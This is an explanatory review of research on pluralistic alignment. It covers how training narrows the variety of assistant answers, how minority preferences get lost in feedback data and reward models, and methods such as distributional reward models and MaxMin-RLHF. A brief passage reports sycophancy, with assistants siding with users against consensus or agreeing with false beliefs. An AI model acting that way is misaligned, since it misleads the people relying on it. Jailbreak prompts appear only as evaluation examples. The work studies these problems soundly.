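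These results reflect the raters' expectations, because the raters read about other people's problems and nobody followed up with the people who had them. Popular Reddit replies are also an imperfect model of good advice, since users may upvote wit or cruelty. The study gives good evidence that variety alone does not improve advice, and weaker evidence that fitting the approach to the situation does.

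Sometimes what the user says determines which response fits. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that normally suggests recipes with animal products but switches to vegan ones when it learns that the user is vegan. A wider range of meat dishes would not meet that user's needs.

### Contested questions

People also ask assistants contested questions, such as "Should my city ban cars from the centre?" If the assistant argued for the ban to half of the residents who asked and against it to the other half, its responses would be diverse overall, but each person would hear only one side and would not know that others had heard the opposite. A single answer that covers air quality, access for disabled people and the effect on shops gives everyone the same range of considerations.

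Presenting several views does harm when the evidence supports only one. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs to hear that large studies have found no link, and an essay for each side would mislead them. Many questions involve disagreements about both facts and values. Researchers can estimate how much a car ban would reduce pollution, but that estimate doesn't settle how much inconvenience cleaner air is worth.

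Training can narrow responses to both factual questions and questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its variety in meaning on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes many contested topics, compared with 62% across all tasks. It lost 79% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The loss on TruthfulQA may be an improvement if the model stopped repeating several different myths. On questions about values, a similar loss could leave users with fewer perspectives to consider.

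### The case for giving everyone the same answer

Consistency has benefits too. If an employee asks twice how much notice she must give and gets two different answers, she cannot rely on either. Inconsistency can also be unfair. If two tenants in identical circumstances ask whether their landlord may keep the deposit, and the assistant encourages one to contest the decision and the other to let it go, one may, purely by chance, recover hundreds of pounds that the other loses.

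Convergence might also improve what the public believes. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarises an argument by the data editor of the Financial Times that chatbots draw people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement, whereas social media draws them towards the fringes. The argument rests on incentives. Social media rewards whatever attracts attention, and its owners can blame users for the content. AI companies' customers usually want factual information, often for important business decisions, and the companies are responsible for their products' errors.

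This is a good reason to expect accuracy when customers can detect mistakes and will leave because of them. It is a weaker reason when people want companionship or reassurance, or cannot tell that an answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy research shows assistants siding with users against a community's judgement, which is the opposite of drawing users towards consensus.

Sycophancy can increase the diversity of responses across users. An assistant that agrees with users who believe antibiotics cure colds, and tells everyone else that they do not, gives more varied answers than one that tells everyone the truth. When answers to a factual question vary with users' beliefs, the variation is a warning sign of sycophancy.

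Giving every user the same answer is most valuable when the evidence supports that answer, but it also means that errors reach everyone. Suppose an assistant accurately estimates that one answer is 60% likely to be right and a second is 40% likely. If it always gives the first, each user has a 60% chance of a correct answer. If it picks between them in proportion to their likelihood, that chance falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving the first answer is therefore better for each individual, but it carries a 40% risk that every user gets a wrong answer.

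That risk matters when people act on the answers at the same time. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) gives the example of separate investment teams that receive similar recommendations and so compound their risk. If 100 funds each follow advice with a 10% chance of failing, ten will fail on average. All 100 would almost never fail together if their recommendations were independent, but they would 10% of the time if they all followed the same one. An assistant can reduce the danger without randomising its answers by stating its uncertainty and describing the main alternative.

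AI assistants have much less reason to give everyone the same answer on questions of taste or values, where there may be no evidence behind a consensus. A long novel that critics love can be the wrong holiday reading for someone who hates long books. An assistant can treat people equally while giving them different replies if they differ in ways that matter to the request.

Even when people want different replies, varying them at random can be worse than not varying them. If 70 of 100 mourners want a secular reply and 30 want a religious one, sending everyone the secular reply suits 70 people. Sending the secular reply to 70 people chosen at random and the religious reply to the rest suits only 58 on average, because nine of the 30 who want the religious reply get it, but 21 of the 70 who want the secular one don't.

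## How minority preferences get lost in feedback data

A developer who wants to give each mourner the right reply first has to find out that 30 in every 100 want a religious one. Feedback can obscure this before training begins. The candidate sets may contain no religious replies, and clicks may not measure how much such a reply matters to the people who want it. Those people may also click less often, or a model may predict their preferences badly. Training then amplifies whichever preference is in the majority in the data.

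### Replies that nobody gets to choose

Candidate sets affect what can be learned from feedback, just as the options in a survey question affect what pollsters learn. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the range of people's preferences these sets cover. They used two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public decisions.

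The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 adults from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a difficult conversation, and chose one of four short replies. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which are traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. The researchers then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

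People's scores varied widely around the balanced point within each country, but the five countries were similar to one another. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced reply. In English, almost every model leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched the models, meaning that both of their scores were at least as high as the lowest score any model had on that dimension.

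The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama reply, which people picked from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States, so it does not mean that the other 59% dislike what assistants write. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and many sets therefore offered two replies from one end of the scale and one from the other. With the default included, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

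Excluding the default also leaves little data per person. Each American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and, on average, chose the default on eight or nine of them. The remaining five or six choices determined both scores, so some of the spread among people is probably chance. The models' scores are much steadier because they average over all the prompts. The evidence that models lean to one side of the human average is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 41%.

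The results for candidate sets are more relevant to training. Averaged across models, sets of four independently written replies included at least one traditional reply 15% of the time and at least one survival reply 30% of the time. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional reply, each reply would have about a 4% chance of being traditional. A developer would then need 23 independent replies for a 60% chance of getting at least one. They would need more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional reply.

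Suppose the same 15% applied to religious replies in the grief example, so that 1,500 out of 10,000 candidate sets included one. If 30% of mourners chose the religious reply whenever they saw one, they would choose it 450 times, or 4.5% of all choices. A reward model that compares replies only within each set could in principle learn the 70:30 split between secular and religious replies from those 1,500 sets. From the other 8,500, it would learn which secular reply people like best.

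Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and coverage of values, although they tested no temperature above 1. This is because a higher temperature can change the wording of responses without changing the values they express. When they asked GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, every reply began "Of course!" and most then asked what was on the user's mind.

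The researchers got more varied replies by having a model write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. In the procrastination example, one reply treated the chat as a welcome break, another offered to talk through the task, another suggested working for five minutes first, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. Across the everyday prompts, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction named neither value, so the models could evidently express both but seldom did by default.

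The models' leanings also varied by language. In French, Italian and Portuguese, they leaned the same way as in English, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but in Hindi it stressed that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

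### What training can learn from narrow candidate sets

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether narrow candidate sets prevent a model from learning a preference. For prompts from PRISM, they prepared three versions of the sets: four independent replies from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and four negatively correlated replies from one Llama model. GPT-4o stood in for the users and always chose the reply that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values.

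The researchers then adapted two Llama models in four ways: prompting with ten examples of chosen replies, fine-tuning on the chosen replies, direct preference optimisation, and group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to a prompt against each other. The table shows how often the judge considered the larger model's new responses more traditional than its original ones. A result of 50% means no change.

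| Method | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, negatively correlated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 54% | 71% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 62% | 59% | 79% |

Every label in this experiment favoured traditional values, so nobody was outvoted. The models still learned little from independent replies, because a choice among four secular replies shows almost nothing about a preference for a traditional one. Drawing the replies from 21 models barely helped, because those models have similar leanings.

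Negatively correlated replies improved the results for all four values, including the secular-rational and self-expression values that models already favour. Win rates ranged from 55% to 96% across the three methods that change a model's parameters. The only exception among the prompt-based tests came when the smaller model was given examples of survival values, where negatively correlated replies had a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for replies from 21 models.

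The reinforcement learning results are harder to compare. With a weak KL penalty, some models trained on independent replies collapsed into refusals, answering "no" to almost everything. The researchers used a stronger penalty for those models, which also limited how far the models could move towards the target value.

GPT-4o both chose the training labels and judged the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 86% for traditional values and 78% for survival values. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors matter little for their main question, because the same judge labelled all three versions of the data and only the candidates differed. But the judge assessed which response expressed a value more strongly, not which was better, so a model could win by preaching in every condolence message even though many religious mourners would not want that.

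The evidence that narrow response sets prevent learning is stronger than the evidence for the remedy. The researchers showed that existing sets fail on two broad dimensions of values, which is enough to establish a problem. They acknowledge that success on the same two dimensions doesn't prove that their method would recover other preferences. The survey participants were also judging replies to other people's prompts, and might have chosen differently if they had been the ones to lose out.

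Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on each one. In most earlier datasets, only one person judged each prompt, so researchers can't distinguish a minority preference from one annotator's unusual taste.

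### Choices that hide how much people care

Even a candidate set that contains every relevant reply records only which one a person chose. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. These numbers measure how much each response helps, and assume that one person's benefit can be compared with another's. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, although B has a much higher average value:

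$$A:\; 0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0=0.60 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 1=0.94$$

The majority would lose 0.1 each by giving up A, and the minority would gain 1 each. More clicks would not reveal the sizes of these losses and gains. In another population, 60% might value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0.9 and B at 1. That population would also vote 60 to 40 for A, but there A has the higher average value, 0.96 compared with 0.40. An algorithm that receives only the votes must treat the two populations alike, so it will choose the worse response for one of them.

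*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces the problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If the reward model's inputs don't include who gave each click, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly benefits most users, but students who need the grants may never hear about them.

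The three researchers proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting reward model. For every response $a$, the wins it predicts add up to the wins in the data:

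$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c)$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $P(a\succ c)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted wins, so a response with more wins in the data must have a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of rewards, and pairs chosen uniformly at random.

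With only two responses, the Borda count is the same as the majority vote, but a third response can change the winner. Suppose the majority values response C at 0.2 and the minority values it at 0.5. A gets 60% of the vote against both B and C, so it averages 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70% and wins. The comparisons with C add some of the missing information by showing that the majority considers B nearly as good as A, while the minority puts A last.

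But if the majority valued C at 0.95, between A and B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win again, although nobody's opinion of A or B had changed. The learned ranking therefore depends on which other responses the developer included. Users can also gain by lying about their preferences, since in the first case A's supporters could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. Ordinary users are unlikely to work this out, but an organised group might.

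Voting does not always hide the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if the variation between people is random and has the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some responses than others, as they do about A.

Noise in people's choices can even help a minority with strong preferences. People who barely prefer A may sometimes pick B, while people who strongly prefer B will pick it more consistently. If everyone in the original example followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the values given, 52% of the majority would choose A and 73% of the minority would choose B, so B would win with 58% of the overall vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that when comparisons are random, the worst-case loss in average value need not grow with the number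 of responses. This does little to help the mourners in the grief example, because their preferences are firm.

Developers could instead ask users to rate how much each response helps and average the ratings. If everyone rated honestly on the same scale, this would identify B. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who exaggerates gains influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A fanatic's preference can be as strong as that of the low-income student for whom the information matters.

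### A range of rewards instead of a single score

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to learn a distribution of possible rewards for each response. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every response, and predicts choices by

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A large standard deviation indicates a response whose value depends on something the model can't see, such as who is asking. It differs from the uncertainty that guides exploration, because more feedback of the same kind does not make it disappear.

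The researchers tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then showed the model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. In one jailbreak, the user asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

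An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A second version of the new method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values, did so on 32% when the researchers compared average rewards, but on 13% when they compared the low ends of the distributions. The improvement therefore came from avoiding responses that might be very bad by one of the two standards. The low-end comparison correctly predicted which response people found more helpful 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

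The distributions also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in rewards for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. A developer who sees a drop like this could look for groups of users who disagree.

The experiment did not test disagreement between groups of users, and a cautious choice of response may serve those groups badly. Each reply to the mourner would disappoint some people, so a developer who always chose the response with the best low-end reward might give everyone a bland "I'm sorry for your loss." The method also cannot tell from a 60:40 vote alone whether the difference in means is small with little disagreement or large with a lot of disagreement. The model has to rely on comparisons with other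 responses to tell these cases apart.

### People whose feedback is scarce or badly predicted

Suppose 30% of mourners are religious, and they rate replies half as often as secular mourners do. They would then make up only about 18% of those who give feedback (0.15/0.85). A developer who knew both groups' response rates could correct for this by counting each religious mourner's feedback twice. Without those rates, the secular majority would look larger than it is.

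Zhang and colleagues found it hard to get balanced feedback even when they paid for it. They wanted their annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI, but people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. In the United States, only 8% had no education beyond secondary school. The task required some English in every country. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers could create subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Because these figures describe paid annotators, they do not show which users of a commercial assistant give feedback least often.

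Developers can fill gaps in human feedback with a model that predicts what each person would choose. This saves money but introduces another inequality, because the model may predict some people's choices much better than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited budget of human labels when a model supplies the rest.

The method starts with a description of each person, called a persona, and a list of pairs of responses. A base model estimates the probability that the persona prefers the first response in each pair. The error is the squared difference between that estimate and the actual choice, which counts as 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. If the model estimates 90%, the error is 0.01 when the persona chooses the first response and 0.81 when it chooses the second. A human label reduces the error to zero. Each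 persona's score is 1 minus its average error.

The developer does not know the errors before buying the labels, so Ding and colleagues estimate them with three larger models. Suppose the base model gives the first response a 90% chance of being preferred, but the larger models give it 30% on average. The expected error is then $0.3\times 0.01+0.7\times 0.81$, or about 0.57. If all the models give it 50%, the expected error is only 0.25. The method therefore gives higher priority to pairs where the base model is confident but the larger models' estimates differ from its own than to pairs where every estimate is 50%.

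At each step, the algorithm buys the label with the largest estimated gain in social welfare, which is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,\big(U_i+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected error for persona $i$ on pair $j$, $M$ is the number of pairs per persona, and $U_i$ is the persona's current estimated score. The weight $w_i$ lets a developer favour a chosen group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The exponent depends on $\rho$, which sets how much extra priority goes to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, with no extra priority when $\rho$ is 1. With $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a persona with a score of 0.77 gets about 26% more priority than one with a score of 0.82. Ding and colleagues prove that buying labels one at a time in this way maximises estimated total welfare for any fixed budget.

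They tested the rule on collections of invented personas from different regions, collecting labels for 20% of the pairs. A random 10% of the personas formed a target group. In the version with priorities, members of this group had twice the normal weight and $\rho$ was −5. The table shows average scores, out of 100, for the African collection.

| Labels bought | All personas | Worst-predicted 10% | Target group |
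|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20%, new rule without priorities | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20%, new rule with priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Nearly all the benefit to the worst-predicted personas came from finding the model's errors more accurately. Across the four main collections, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised their score by less than 0.3 points when no group had priority. With $\rho$ at 1, doubling the weight of the target group's members gave this tenth of the personas more than a third of the labels and raised their score by 9 to 10 points, but everyone else did somewhat worse.

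Ding and colleagues then trained assistants by direct preference optimisation on the mixture of bought labels and predictions. With priorities, the new rule achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from replacing all the predictions with true labels. An earlier method, which combines disagreement between models with variety in the prompts, achieved 50% to 59%, but the two methods differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the 100-point scale. In the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, doing so changed each of the trained assistant's scores by at most 0.13 points. The experiment therefore supports the method of finding errors, but gives little reason to think that deciding whom to favour had much effect on the final assistant.

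In a small additional test, 13 people ranked written responses by how well each suited a description of someone else. They did not know which assistant had produced each response. Responses from the new rule had an average rank of 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on all the true labels.

In this study, "welfare" means how accurately the training data represent a person's preferences, not how well the person is doing. The preferences in these collections were synthetic, so the labels the algorithm obtained did not come from real people. The method also needs a description of each person, which a developer would not have for someone who writes only "I'm struggling with a loss."

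The rule can also fail if the larger models make the same mistakes as the base model. Suppose all of them give a religious mourner a 90% chance of preferring the secular reply, but the mourner prefers the religious one. The estimated error is 0.09, so the algorithm will probably use its budget elsewhere, although the true error is 0.81. The monoculture that Zhang and colleagues found makes such shared mistakes plausible. The algorithm also takes the candidate replies as given, so if both are secular, even a perfect label records only which one a religious mourner minds less.

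## Ways to answer users who want different things

Suppose a developer has overcome the problems of collecting feedback and knows that 70% of mourners prefer the secular reply and 30% the religious one. The developer still has to decide what to send to someone who has written only "I'm struggling with a loss." We can compare five possible policies by scoring a reply 1 if it matches the mourner's preference and 0 if it doesn't.

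| Policy | Mourners who prefer the secular reply | Mourners who prefer the religious reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular reply for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Random mix in the ratio 70:30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| One reply that covers both | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| Ask first, then match | $1-c$ | $1-c$ | $1-c$ |
| Guess each person's preference | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |

Here $v$ is the value of a reply that combines both kinds of comfort, $c$ is the value the user loses by being asked an extra question, and $a$ is the assistant's chance of guessing correctly. For simplicity, the table uses the same $v$, $c$ and $a$ for both groups.

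Varying replies at random serves a minority poorly, because most religious replies go to people who don't want them. It works better if users can ask for another reply, since three attempts would include at least one religious reply 66% of the time. But a mourner has to know that a different kind of reply exists and feel like trying again.

A combined reply might offer sympathy, suggest talking to friends, and add that some people find strength in prayer. On average, it is better than the secular reply only if $v$ is above 0.70, but it is better for religious mourners than the random mix if $v$ is above 0.30. The survey by Zhang and colleagues included balanced replies but recorded only which replies people liked best, so it can't show how large $v$ is.

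Asking first is better on average than the secular reply if $c$ is below 0.30. This penalty for asking is probably small for someone planning a holiday and larger for someone in grief, who may not want to answer a question before hearing a kind word. An assistant can reduce it by offering brief sympathy before asking whether the person would like to talk about faith.

Guessing what each user wants improves the average score only if the assistant is right more than 70% of the time. If it is right two times in three, the average score is slightly lower than if it had ignored users' differences, although the religious mourners' score rises from 0 to 0.67.

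### Showing, steering and matching

These policies correspond to three proposals for what it means for an assistant to respect disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls them Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer, as a list or in a single synthesis. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest finding these answers by surveying people, grouping similar responses, and polling again to see which groups have enough support.

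Requiring a minimum level of support can exclude small minorities. If an answer needs the support of 5% of people to be included, a form of comfort that matters to 3% of mourners is left out. Relying on popular support alone could also create false balance by including a widespread mistake. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, therefore calls for evidence that each viewpoint is relevant or defensible, and doesn't require the answer to represent viewpoints in proportion to how common they are.

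One way to score a combined answer is to ask each group whether it feels represented. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) does this for statements meant to bridge divisions between lawmakers. Its coverage score is the share of groups whose average rating of the statement reaches a set threshold, so small groups count as much as large ones. For example, if four groups have five, four, two and two members, a statement that satisfies only the two largest scores 0.5, even though they include nine of the 13 people. Longer statements can score higher simply by mentioning more positions, so coverage is a poor measure of whether anyone would want to read them.

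Developers can also train a model to present several perspectives in a single answer. Earlier systems collected answers from several models, each adapted to a different community, and used another model to merge them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to do this alone. Ordinary user feedback may discourage such answers, since Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer assertive ones.

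Steerable pluralism means that the assistant can answer faithfully from a specified perspective. Asking users what they want and guessing it both depend on this ability, because knowing that a mourner wants a religious reply doesn't help if the assistant can't write a good one. The reply has to reflect the requested perspective, not just differ from the default reply. For example, adding "God bless" to a secular reply changes it without offering religious comfort.

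Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would, like the random mix in the table. This is useful for predicting how people will answer a survey. Sorensen and colleagues gave several language models multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality, and compared their answers before and after alignment training. In nearly every comparison, the answers were further from people's after the training. On questions put to Americans, for example, the distance for Google's Gemma model rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions.

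Matching the proportions of opinion in a population is less useful to a person who wants advice. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. An assistant that matched these proportions would give one user in ten lower taxes on the wealthy as the only answer.

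A developer who does want to match a distribution has to enforce the target strongly. Dierking and colleagues show that the optimal policy under their method is a compromise between what ordinary RLHF would produce and the target:

$$p(s)\;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\lambda}\,q(s)^{\lambda}$$

$p(s)$ is the share of replies that express perspective $s$, $q(s)$ is its target share, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). In the grief example, with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ and a target of 70:30, fewer than one reply in 100 is religious when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and only about one in six is religious even when $\lambda$ is 0.9.

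In practice, the method pools replies to many prompts before comparing them with the target, because judging each prompt separately would take too many samples. An assistant could therefore meet its target share of religious replies through other subjects, such as weddings and holidays, while still giving every mourner the secular reply.

### The average and the worst-off

Choosing a policy also means deciding how to weigh one group's score against another's. An average criterion favours the policy with the highest mean score. A worst-off criterion favours the policy whose lowest score is highest, whatever happens to everyone else. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that connects the two:

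$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s score and $n$ is the number of people. When $\alpha=0$, the formula gives the ordinary average. Low scores matter more as $\alpha$ rises, until only the lowest one counts. The formula would divide by zero at $\alpha=1$, so the geometric mean replaces it there.

Suppose the developer can choose only the probability of sending each reply, and $u_i$ is a mourner's chance of getting the reply they prefer. The best ratio of secular to religious replies is then $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ near zero, nearly everyone gets the secular reply. With $\alpha=1$, the best mix is 70:30, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches 50:50, where both groups score 0.50.

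If the reference policy gives each reply equally often, the optimal RLHF policy has the same ratio, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. A developer who sets $\beta$ to 0.1 therefore gets the mix that someone who cared almost entirely about the average would choose, though the developer may not have considered fairness.

Maximizing the average score and maximizing the worst-off group's score conflict much less when the assistant can match replies to users. If asking a question lowers each user's score by 0.1, asking first gives everyone 0.90, which is better than any random mix of replies on both measures.

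Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built the worst-off criterion into training. They also proved that a policy trained on one shared reward must fall short of what a group could have had from its own, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Their alternative gives each group $u$ its own reward model $r_u$ and pursues

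$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The method doesn't require knowing in advance who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. During policy training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the assistant to raise that reward.

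In the grief example, an assistant that began with secular replies would move towards religious ones until secular users became the worse-off group. If it could write only the two original replies, and both groups cared equally, it would settle near a 50:50 split. But a combined reply worth more than 0.50 to each group would do better, so the algorithm also rewards finding common ground.

In a small experiment with film reviews, four-fifths of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easier case than choosing between a secular and a religious condolence, because the two preferences were compatible.

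The larger experiment used GPT-4 to imitate people in three pairs of groups with different preferences. In one pair, a single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were the same size. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained assistants with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. The table gives the range of win rates across the three pairs.

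| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 54–56% | 45–46% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 54–56% | 52–54% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 55–58% | 56–60% |

MaxMin-RLHF served the second group much better than ordinary training on lopsided data did, without visibly hurting the first. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the groups behind their separate reward models as evenly sized, so it is fairer to compare their method with a single reward model trained on equal groups. In that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group is 2 to 8 points, which a test with only 50 prompts can't measure precisely. A developer who knows the groups could get much of the benefit just by giving them equal weight in the data.

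The worst-off criterion also has problems that a better experiment wouldn't solve. Suppose one policy gives the majority a score of 0.90 and the minority 0.30, while another gives them 0.40 and 0.31. The criterion ranks the second higher, although the minority gains almost nothing and the majority loses more than half its score. The criterion also protects only the groups that the developer has allowed for, so a small third group may be counted as part of a larger one and go unprotected.

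Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which Bradley-Terry rewards don't provide. Training several reward models also takes a lot of compute, and balancing competing goals can make training unstable, according to *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences that needs less compute.

### A minority-aware predictor

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) sorted users in a similar way for research on emotional support. They used 1,300 conversations in which people seeking help rated their supporter's messages from 1 to 5, and tried to predict whether each rating would be high (4 or 5) or low.

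They began with two copies of a language model and assigned each user to the copy that better predicted the user's conversations. They then trained each copy on data from its users and repeated both steps. In the best version, weighted F1, a measure of predictive accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.37 to 0.70 for the minority and from 0.74 to 0.86 for all users.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Fu and colleagues defined the minority as users who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time, so a model could improve simply by learning to expect low ratings from them. The results fit this explanation. The model became much better at predicting the minority's low ratings, but slightly worse at predicting their high ones. It also became worse at predicting the majority's low ratings. The researchers picked the best round of training using the same data on which they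 reported results, which tends to make results look better than they are.

Their full method added reinforcement learning, with a separate reference model for each group, and its gains were much smaller. Weighted F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.75 in one version of the model, rose from 0.75 to 0.77 in another, and stayed the same in the third.

Both groups rated messages that reflected feelings or offered reassurance highly more often than questions and suggestions, so they didn't want opposite things. The difference was larger in the minority (44% compared with 33%) than in the majority (94% compared with 91%). The method predicts satisfaction but doesn't change replies, so its main use would be to warn a developer that some users are unhappy even when average satisfaction is good.

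### Whether the assistant can still change perspective

Asking first works only if the assistant can act on the answer, and experiments by Dierking and colleagues show that one-sided training can greatly weaken that ability. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the right answer both when told to take one side and when told to take the other. For a Llama model, the share of steerable questions among those it had not seen in training fell from 88% to 0.9% after three passes through one-sided training data. The share of questions on which it could identify the answer that matched each view fell from 76% to 11%.

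At that point, asking mourners what they wanted would be worse than not asking, since religious mourners would have to answer the question and still get the secular reply. But these figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the loss was much milder when the model answered in its own words. When it was asked to speak for the side it had been trained against, its answers fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 means balance.

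A stronger KL penalty slowed the loss of steerability on multiple-choice questions, but after reinforcement learning, the models trained with the strongest penalties were among the least steerable in written answers. Extra training in recognising which view each answer expresses worked better, raising both multiple-choice scores above 90%. Dierking and colleagues point out that some of that recovery may reflect the similar wording of the recognition questions and the steering instructions.

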